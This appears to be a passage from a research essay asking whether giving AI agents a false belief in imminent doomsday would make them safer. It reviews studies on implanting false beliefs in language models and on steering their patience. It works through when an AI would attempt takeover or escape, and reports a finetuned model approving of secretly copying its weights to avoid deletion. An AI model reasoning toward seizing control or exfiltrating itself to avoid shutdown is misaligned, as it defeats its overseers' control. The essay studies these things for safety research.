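Ordinary experience may weaken such a threat less than it weakens a doomsday prediction. A doomsday prediction is proved wrong when its date passes, whatever the AI has done, but an AI that never harms humans doesn't learn what would happen if it did. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that could jump off a cliff. If it never jumps, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe, so it may go on believing that the cliff is deadly however long it lives.

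### Haste and deterrence

A simulation belief places prizes and penalties in worlds the AI considers reasonably likely, whereas a doomsday belief leaves all later ones in worlds it considers very unlikely. If an AI with near-term goals gives the world a probability of only p = 0.0001 of surviving, a penalty of 1,000 units after the predicted end counts as 0.1. The AI would do something forbidden for a gain of 0.2 units today, even if it were sure to be penalized should the world survive. To deter it as strongly as before, developers would have to threaten 10 million units. A promised prize loses value in the same way.

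Penalties before the date still count in full, but the AI has less to lose as the date approaches. Suppose it earns 1 unit for each day it keeps working, and could gain 20 units at once through misconduct that would get it switched off the next day. If 30 days remain after today, it would lose 30 units by misbehaving, so it behaves, but if only 15 remain, it would lose less than it gains, so it misbehaves. An AI that expects to work for years would lose hundreds of units, so it has no reason to misbehave for 20.

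The belief can also make an AI stop waiting for a better opportunity. Suppose an AI could gain 100 units from seizing control, even for only a few weeks. It has a 5% chance of succeeding now and expects a 60% chance next year. If it tries and fails, it loses the 4 units it could earn by behaving until the end of the month. An AI that expects the world to continue may well wait for the better odds. An AI that is almost certain the world will end this month makes the attempt now, because the attempt is worth 5 units and good behaviour is worth 4.

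Developers might prefer this attempt to the later one, since they would probably defeat it and learn what the AI wanted. But a desperate attempt can still do a lot of damage. Matolcsi gives a similar warning about an AI racing to take over before humans or other AIs can stop it. The AI might choose a quick, reliable, violent method even if killing people would lose it part of its prize, because a better chance of being first could matter more to it.

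For an AI with only long-term goals, none of this applies, because p multiplies both the prizes and the penalties. Suppose that, if the world survives, a successful escape would bring the AI 500 units and a failed one a penalty of 1,000, and that the attempt has a 60% chance of failure. The attempt is worth −400 units if the AI is certain the world will survive and −0.04 units at p = 0.0001, so the AI doesn't try in either case. If the chance of failure fell to 20%, it would try in both. It will also wait for the same opportunity as before, unless it hopes to prevent the end or no longer believes what its developers say about the penalty.

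### Which agents would become safer

A doomsday belief would make an AI safer if the AI can get most of what it wants before the date by doing its job, and if its dangerous long-term plans require a sacrifice larger than pL. The AI must also think that it can't affect the end and can't easily find out whether the belief is true. Such an AI would give up those plans and keep doing its job.

Near-certainty that the world will end soon would make an AI less safe if the AI wants things soon and behaves well mainly because of what would happen to it later. The belief would also be more dangerous to the AI's developers if the AI cares a great deal about the world's survival and thinks breaking rules could save the world, or if it would rather the world ended and could help that happen.

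If an AI cares only about the distant future and can't affect whether the world ends soon, becoming nearly certain that it will would leave the AI about as dangerous as before, though it might trust its developers less. This is the sort of AI that developers would most want to be able to make myopic.

Whether believing that the world will end soon makes an AI safer or more dangerous depends on its goals, on how it divides its concern between now and later, and on what it thinks it can do about the end. This weakens the proposal's main attraction, which was that developers would not need to know the AI's goals. Without knowing these things, they could make a well-behaved AI reckless by giving it the belief, and if they did know them, they could often tell whether the AI was dangerous without deceiving it.

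## Whether language models can be made to hold and act on such a belief

The proposal also depends on whether developers can give an AI a false belief that it then relies on when it plans. Most of the evidence comes from large language models. Researchers have become fairly good at changing what these models believe about subjects such as golfers and baking temperatures for cakes. Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing how a model plans after being made to believe the world will end soon, so for now the evidence is limited to studies of related questions.

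### How synthetic document finetuning works

The most successful method is synthetic document finetuning, in which developers train a model further on generated documents that treat a false claim as true. Slocum and colleagues begin with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. If the claim is that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the description also covers the reasons for this and some of its consequences. A language model uses the description to list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and then ideas for documents of each type. It then writes, criticises and revises the documents. This produces 40,000 documents averaging about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and costs roughly $80.

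The researchers then train the target model to predict the text of these documents, just as it was originally trained on text from the web. They mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each generated document. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up its new belief where it isn't relevant. After training on documents about a drug for motor neurone disease, it may mention the drug to somebody who asks about careers in healthcare policy. Similarly, a model trained to believe that an asteroid will soon end the world might mention the asteroid in unrelated conversations.

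The variety of the documents matters a great deal. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the description answers direct questions about the claim as well as one trained on varied documents, but it is much less likely to use the claim in other reasoning. The documents' apparent authority matters less. Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to cite real experts, invented experts or nobody recognisable, and found no strong effect on the model's belief. These models seem to respond more to repetition and consistency than to who makes the claim, so distrust of the source may limit their certainty less than it would limit a careful Bayesian's.

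### What happened to 24 false beliefs

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four classes by how strongly each conflicted with the model's existing knowledge.

| Class of claim | Example | When challenged | Strict test of the model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually held | Looked true in every case |
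| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually held | Looked true in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Usually held | Looked false |
| Egregious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often gave way | Looked false |

The researchers tested how widely the model applied a belief by giving it tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For the cake claim, they asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The model usually relied on the false claims, except for some of the egregious ones.

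The researchers also tried to talk the model out of its beliefs. They told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and they had another model argue with it over four turns. Most beliefs survived, and the model often tried to persuade the other one. In a separate experiment with Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking made almost no difference. When the researchers put the false claim in the model's instructions instead of training the model on it, the model used the claim in its work but often abandoned it under pressure.

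The last column of the table describes a test of the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the model is reading a true statement or a false one. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. The stricter probes, trained on examples of both true and false implanted claims, could still pick out most of the false ones. Slocum and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the model disbelieved the claims, because the probes may have detected a quirk of the generated documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. But a very capable model that knew about the method might detect the same quirk in itself.

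The egregious beliefs were inconsistent as well as fragile. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could spot the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the same law. A model that believed in the same way that an asteroid would soon end the world might decline to save money for that reason, and then point out the flaws in a newspaper article predicting the impact.

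### Which class the end of the world belongs to

Slocum and colleagues found that claims about events after the training data ends were the easiest to implant, but this may not hold for a claim that an asteroid will hit next year. Most of the claims they implanted denied surprising events that had really happened, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The model often found it plausible, before any training, that nothing remarkable had occurred, whereas a doomsday claim predicts something unprecedented.

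The probability that the model gave to the false answer before training was the best predictor of success, and it accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most of the researchers' tests. A model that has read many failed prophecies will presumably give a very low probability to the world ending next year. But egregious claims became easier to implant when the researchers used more documents, so a low starting probability doesn't necessarily rule out success.

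The forum post *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* gives some reason to think that a language model can be trained to accept a dramatic claim about the future. Its author trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents in which an invented research body, the Machine Cognition Consortium, announces in 2027 that the most advanced language models are moral persons. The author expected it to be difficult to make the model accept this claim, but the model accepted it about as readily as it would have accepted a plausible one.

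Whether a model comes to believe that the world will end soon would therefore depend largely on the story it is given. A newly discovered comet contradicts little that a model has read, whereas a claim that the Sun will go out in March contradicts basic physics. Even a belief about the comet would affect far more of the model's other beliefs than one about the temperature of an oven does. The documents would have to explain, for instance, why people are still asking for help with next summer's weddings. Slocum and colleagues point out that they implanted isolated facts, and that many safety applications may need large systems of connected beliefs.

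### Believing whatever the prompt states

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim its developers put between two special tags in its instructions. If this worked well, developers could change when the model believes the asteroid will hit by editing one line.

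They generated about 10,000 false claims in 31 subject areas and wrote documents for them as before, but put each claim between the tags at the start of its documents. They also included some true claims, so that the model would not learn to treat the tags as a sign of falsehood. They then gave the model new claims between the tags and measured its belief rate, the share of responses that acted on the claim without naming the instructions as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B, a small model, was 0.09 before training. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

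The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rates were lower on claims from two public datasets. The beliefs were also weaker under push-back than those from ordinary synthetic document finetuning. The researchers asked the model whether it was sure, then told it that authoritative sources stated the opposite, and counted a belief as held only if the model still asserted it after both challenges. Results were worst for egregious claims and for claims about events after the training data ends.

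This makes it harder to instill a belief in an imminent doomsday, which has to be an event after the training data ends. The researchers' explanation is that a model has no information about such events, so it attributes the claim to the instructions that contained it. Ordinary synthetic document finetuning avoids this problem because the instructions don't contain the claim.

Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a claim without mentioning where it came from. This raised the belief rate to about the level of ordinary synthetic document finetuning on some tests, but they acknowledge that the model may only have learned not to mention the tags. To check, they read the model's activations with a method that shows which words it is inclined towards. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent when the original model processed a false claim,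 but not when the trained model did, which is some evidence that the trained model wasn't just pretending to believe the claim.

They do not claim this for beliefs about the model's own situation, where they measured only whether its behaviour changed. So it is still unclear whether the method could make an AI believe that its developers are about to delete it.

### Why a belief rate is not a credence

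A belief rate of 0.86 is a share of responses, not a credence of 86%. An agent's responses show how sure it is only when its choice depends on its confidence. A baker who is 70% sure that cakes need 450°F will set the oven to 450°F every time, and so will a baker who is 99.9999% sure. Both have a belief rate of 1, but an agent would have to be about as sure that the world will end soon as the second baker is about cakes to ignore a long-term gain of several hundred thousand times the sacrifice.

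The two numbers also have different consequences for planning. An agent that gives survival a 14% chance weighs that chance against what is at stake in each decision. If developers run 1,000 copies of a model whose belief rate is 0.86, up to 140 of them may act as if they had never heard of the asteroid. Some of the 140 will instead act on the claim but say it came from their instructions. Those that ignore the asteroid will plan for the long term even without a large prize at stake.

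Even if a model acts on a claim in all of 1,000 independent responses, the true share of responses in which it would not could be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Ruling out a share of one in a million would take about three million responses without an exception, and even that would not show how sure the model was in each response.

Neither study measured certainty close to what a doomsday belief requires. To learn as much about a language model as economists learned about Harold Camping's followers, researchers would have to offer it choices with a large prize in the unlikely event that the world survives.

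### Do models act on what they believe?

The argument assumes that an agent multiplies what it could gain by the probability of gaining it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models behave this way when the odds are moderate. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, asking whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher result. For each case, they separately asked the models three questions about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision.

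If a model has a stable belief about a patient, one number should be enough to predict all 16 answers. It was nearly enough for the most capable models. When two cases were compared, the estimated belief put the model's answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. In the best models, a single question asking for a probability captured over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were much less consistent.

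Some of the decisions were bets, such as one that gains 19 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. An agent should take this bet if the event is more than 5% likely, by the same reasoning that gives the threshold for a long-term action. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds the researchers plotted, came close to following such rules whether the choice was described as a bet, a pair of losses or a probability threshold. When the choice was a bet, weaker models often took it only at better odds.

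This supports the argument's description of a capable agent, but only for thresholds between 5% and 33%. The analysis treated any stated probability below one in 10,000 as one in 10,000, so it could not distinguish a model 99.99% sure from one 99.9999% sure. The researchers also told the models what was at stake, whereas a scheming AI would have to weigh stakes of its own.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief can depend on the reasoning it has just produced. They had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. An AI that works for weeks will reason about its situation many times, so even a belief that developers have trained into its weights may vary in strength over that period.

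A model's stated probability can also leave out information that the model uses in its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tested this with four models on four medical tasks. If the stated probability that a patient was ill reflected all the information the model used in its diagnosis, adding the diagnosis would not improve predictions of whether the patient was ill. It did improve them in all 16 combinations of model and task, though only slightly for the strongest models. Adding the diagnosis reduced prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning, compared with 15% for a smaller Llama model.

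Small discrepancies between the probability a model states and the one it acts on matter much more for a doomsday believer than for a doctor. A model that says the end is certain but acts on a leftover doubt of one in 1,000 will still give up 1 unit now for a gain of 10,000 later, and its developers would not learn this by asking it.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by holding a belief but not using it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved around a 9 × 9 grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, the key and the door, and inferred from its moves which positions it seemed to value. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses by not making the best move given its own beliefs.

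Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move immediately and 0.268 when they let it reason first. In three cases the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. The exact size of the gap isn't very reliable, because the estimated values predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. But the improvement suggests that reasoning helps a model act on its beliefs. If so, the models most likely to act on a doomsday belief are also most likely to work out that it leaves them some reason to plan ahead.

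### A belief that stayed in its own corner

The moral personhood experiment is the most similar to the doomsday proposal, because it implanted a belief about the future that ought to change how a model treats its own interests. After training, the author asked the model 50 questions about an AI that had stolen from its user because it was doing degrading work without pay. The share of responses that sided with the AI rose from almost none to 38%.

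The author then had another model test the trained model in seven longer scenarios, with five conversations each. In an interview about the welfare of AI systems, the trained model called itself a moral person, although the documents had said that only 11 models qualified and it was not one of them. In one conversation, it also approved of secretly copying its weights to another server to avoid deletion. In another scenario, it invented so many failed actions that the results were hard to interpret. In the other five, which included an imminent shutdown and a request to delete another AI, it behaved much like the original model.

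One explanation is that the model needed a cue. It seldom mentioned moral personhood unless the conversation contained something related to the documents, such as the year 2027. The standard tests of belief contained many such cues, which may be why it did so well on them. A doomsday belief with this weakness would show up whenever developers asked about the asteroid, but might have no effect when the AI was deciding whether to keep a password. The experiment tested only one belief in one model, and used far fewer documents than Slocum and colleagues did.

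A different kind of training might generalise further. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by somebody with a particular belief about themselves. The reactions almost never named the belief, but the models became 14 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose responses that fitted it in areas outside the training, such as how they coped with problems and what they remembered. On factual questions they could answer, models trained to react as if they were incapable said "I don't know" three to six times as often as models with the opposite training.

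Developers could similarly train a model on the reactions of someone who expects the world to end in December. Wu and colleagues found that reactions spread furthest when the model learned them as its own replies. In Llama 3.1 8B, this training produced a shift of 22 points, compared with 11 when the same sentences appeared as examples on a worksheet. However, someone who expects the end in December and someone who doesn't care about January would react the same way to many events. A model might learn the indifference instead of the belief, which would change its values.

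### How patient language models are

A doomsday belief would combine with whatever patience a model already has. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured that patience with a questionnaire that psychologists use for people, which offers 27 choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. The usual formula for such choices weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + kt), which is also the formula for an agent that is unsure of the rate of a constant hazard. The value of k was about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the language models, so a reward 100 days away kept about 43% of its value for people and at least 67% for the models.

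Their patience was not very stable, however. Reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions that encouraged models to focus on either the present or the future. Only the two reasoning models tested, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, shifted their choices accordingly.

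Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested how models respond to a deadline, which resembles a doomsday date. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts said the money had to be useful within one to five years, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B still chose the later sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. The best commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, chose the $20,000 in 95 to 100% of cases.

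Capable models can therefore disregard anything that comes after a stated deadline. But this deadline was certain, so the size of the later sum did not affect the right answer. If the prompt had given a 1% chance that the deadline would not apply, the $500,000 would have had an expected value of only $5,000, and the $20,000 would still have been the better choice. A later sum of $5 million would have had an expected value of $50,000, making it the better choice. The researchers did not test whether models would switch.

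### Steering a model's patience

Researchers can also change a model's patience by editing its activations. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) had Qwen3-32B process pairs of answers to the same questions, one about the short term and the other about the long term. They subtracted the average activations for the short-term answers from those for the long-term answers to get a direction. Adding a multiple of this direction to the model's activations while it answers a new question steers it towards the long term, and subtracting it steers the model towards the short term.

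They then asked the model whether a user should take one sum of money now or a larger one later, with delays from an hour to ten years. Without steering, it recommended the later sum in 55% of cases. Strong steering towards the long term raised this to 80%, and equally strong steering towards the short term lowered it to 36%. Steering in a random direction by the same amount had smaller effects with no consistent pattern. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a similar result in Qwen3-4B, where steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4.

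The effect was greatest at long delays. At ten years, the model needed a reward over 56 times as large to wait when steered towards the short term as when steered towards the long term. The short-term version always recommended the immediate sum, even when the later one was 100 times as large. If it valued money in proportion to the amount and discounted at a constant rate, its yearly discount factor b must have been below 0.63. It would then turn down a billion units in 100 years for 1 unit now, but might not turn down a billion units in ten years.

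Steering has some advantages over implanting a belief. Developers can adjust its strength, and they don't need to deceive the model. The effect also doesn't depend on a story that evidence could refute, so the impatience should last beyond any particular date. But developers have to keep intervening for as long as the model runs, and they can't be sure what they are changing. Mráz and Shenk note that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract, so their steering direction may not represent time alone.

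Steering can also damage a model's work. Mráz and Shenk gave the model 180 requests for travel itineraries and checked whether its plans made sense. Moderate steering towards the long term improved the plans, while steering towards the short term made them worse. A doomsday belief should do less harm here, because someone who expects the world to end in December can still plan a good trip in June. But Sutradhar and Roger found that implanting a single claim through synthetic document finetuning made a model worse at telling real things from invented ones.

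### The experiment that would decide it

To test the doomsday proposal, researchers would need a model with goals that extend past the predicted date, since otherwise there would be no long-term planning for the belief to prevent. They might train a model to value both how much forest exists in fifty years and how much it can plant this month. They would then use synthetic document finetuning to convince two copies of the model that a comet will hit the Earth in December. Astronomers in the first copy's documents would give the world a 1 in 100 chance of surviving, and those in the second copy's documents would give it a 1 in 10,000 chance. The researchers would train a third copy on documents about an equally famous comet that is certain to miss, to show what effects the training has apart from the belief.

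The researchers would offer each copy a series of trades, as economists did with Camping's followers, but with far larger prizes. Suppose that before the training the model gives up 1 unit of forest this month for anything above 2 units later. If it demands 200 afterward, its survival probability p must be 2/200, or 1%. The model's ordinary impatience affects both figures equally, so it cancels. If the model weighs probabilities as the argument assumes, and believes its documents, the copy whose documents give a 1 in 10,000 chance of survival should demand 20,000 units. If that copy refuses even a billion, it is either far more certain than its documents or ignoring small probabilities. If it still accepts anything above 2, the belief isn't affecting its decisions.

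They would also include choices that require no sacrifice, such as whether to keep access to a seed bank that could be useful next year. The argument predicts that the copies expecting the comet to hit will keep this access as often as the copy expecting it to miss. If they keep it less often, the belief is making them more short-sighted than an expected-utility agent would be. Some of these choices should come up during long tasks that never mention comets or dates, because the belief about moral personhood had so little effect without a cue.

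Finally, the researchers would tell some of the copies that the comet had missed, and tell the same to a copy they had steered towards the short term. A model that had stopped planning for the long term only because of the comet should start again, while the steered one should keep favouring the short term.

They would have to repeat all this as models improve, because existing studies disagree about what to expect. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic document finetuning worked better in larger models and still worked when models knew about the technique. Sutradhar and Roger, whose largest model had 27 billion parameters, think that more capable models could be harder to convince, since they have stronger prior beliefs and are better at noticing claims that conflict with what they know.
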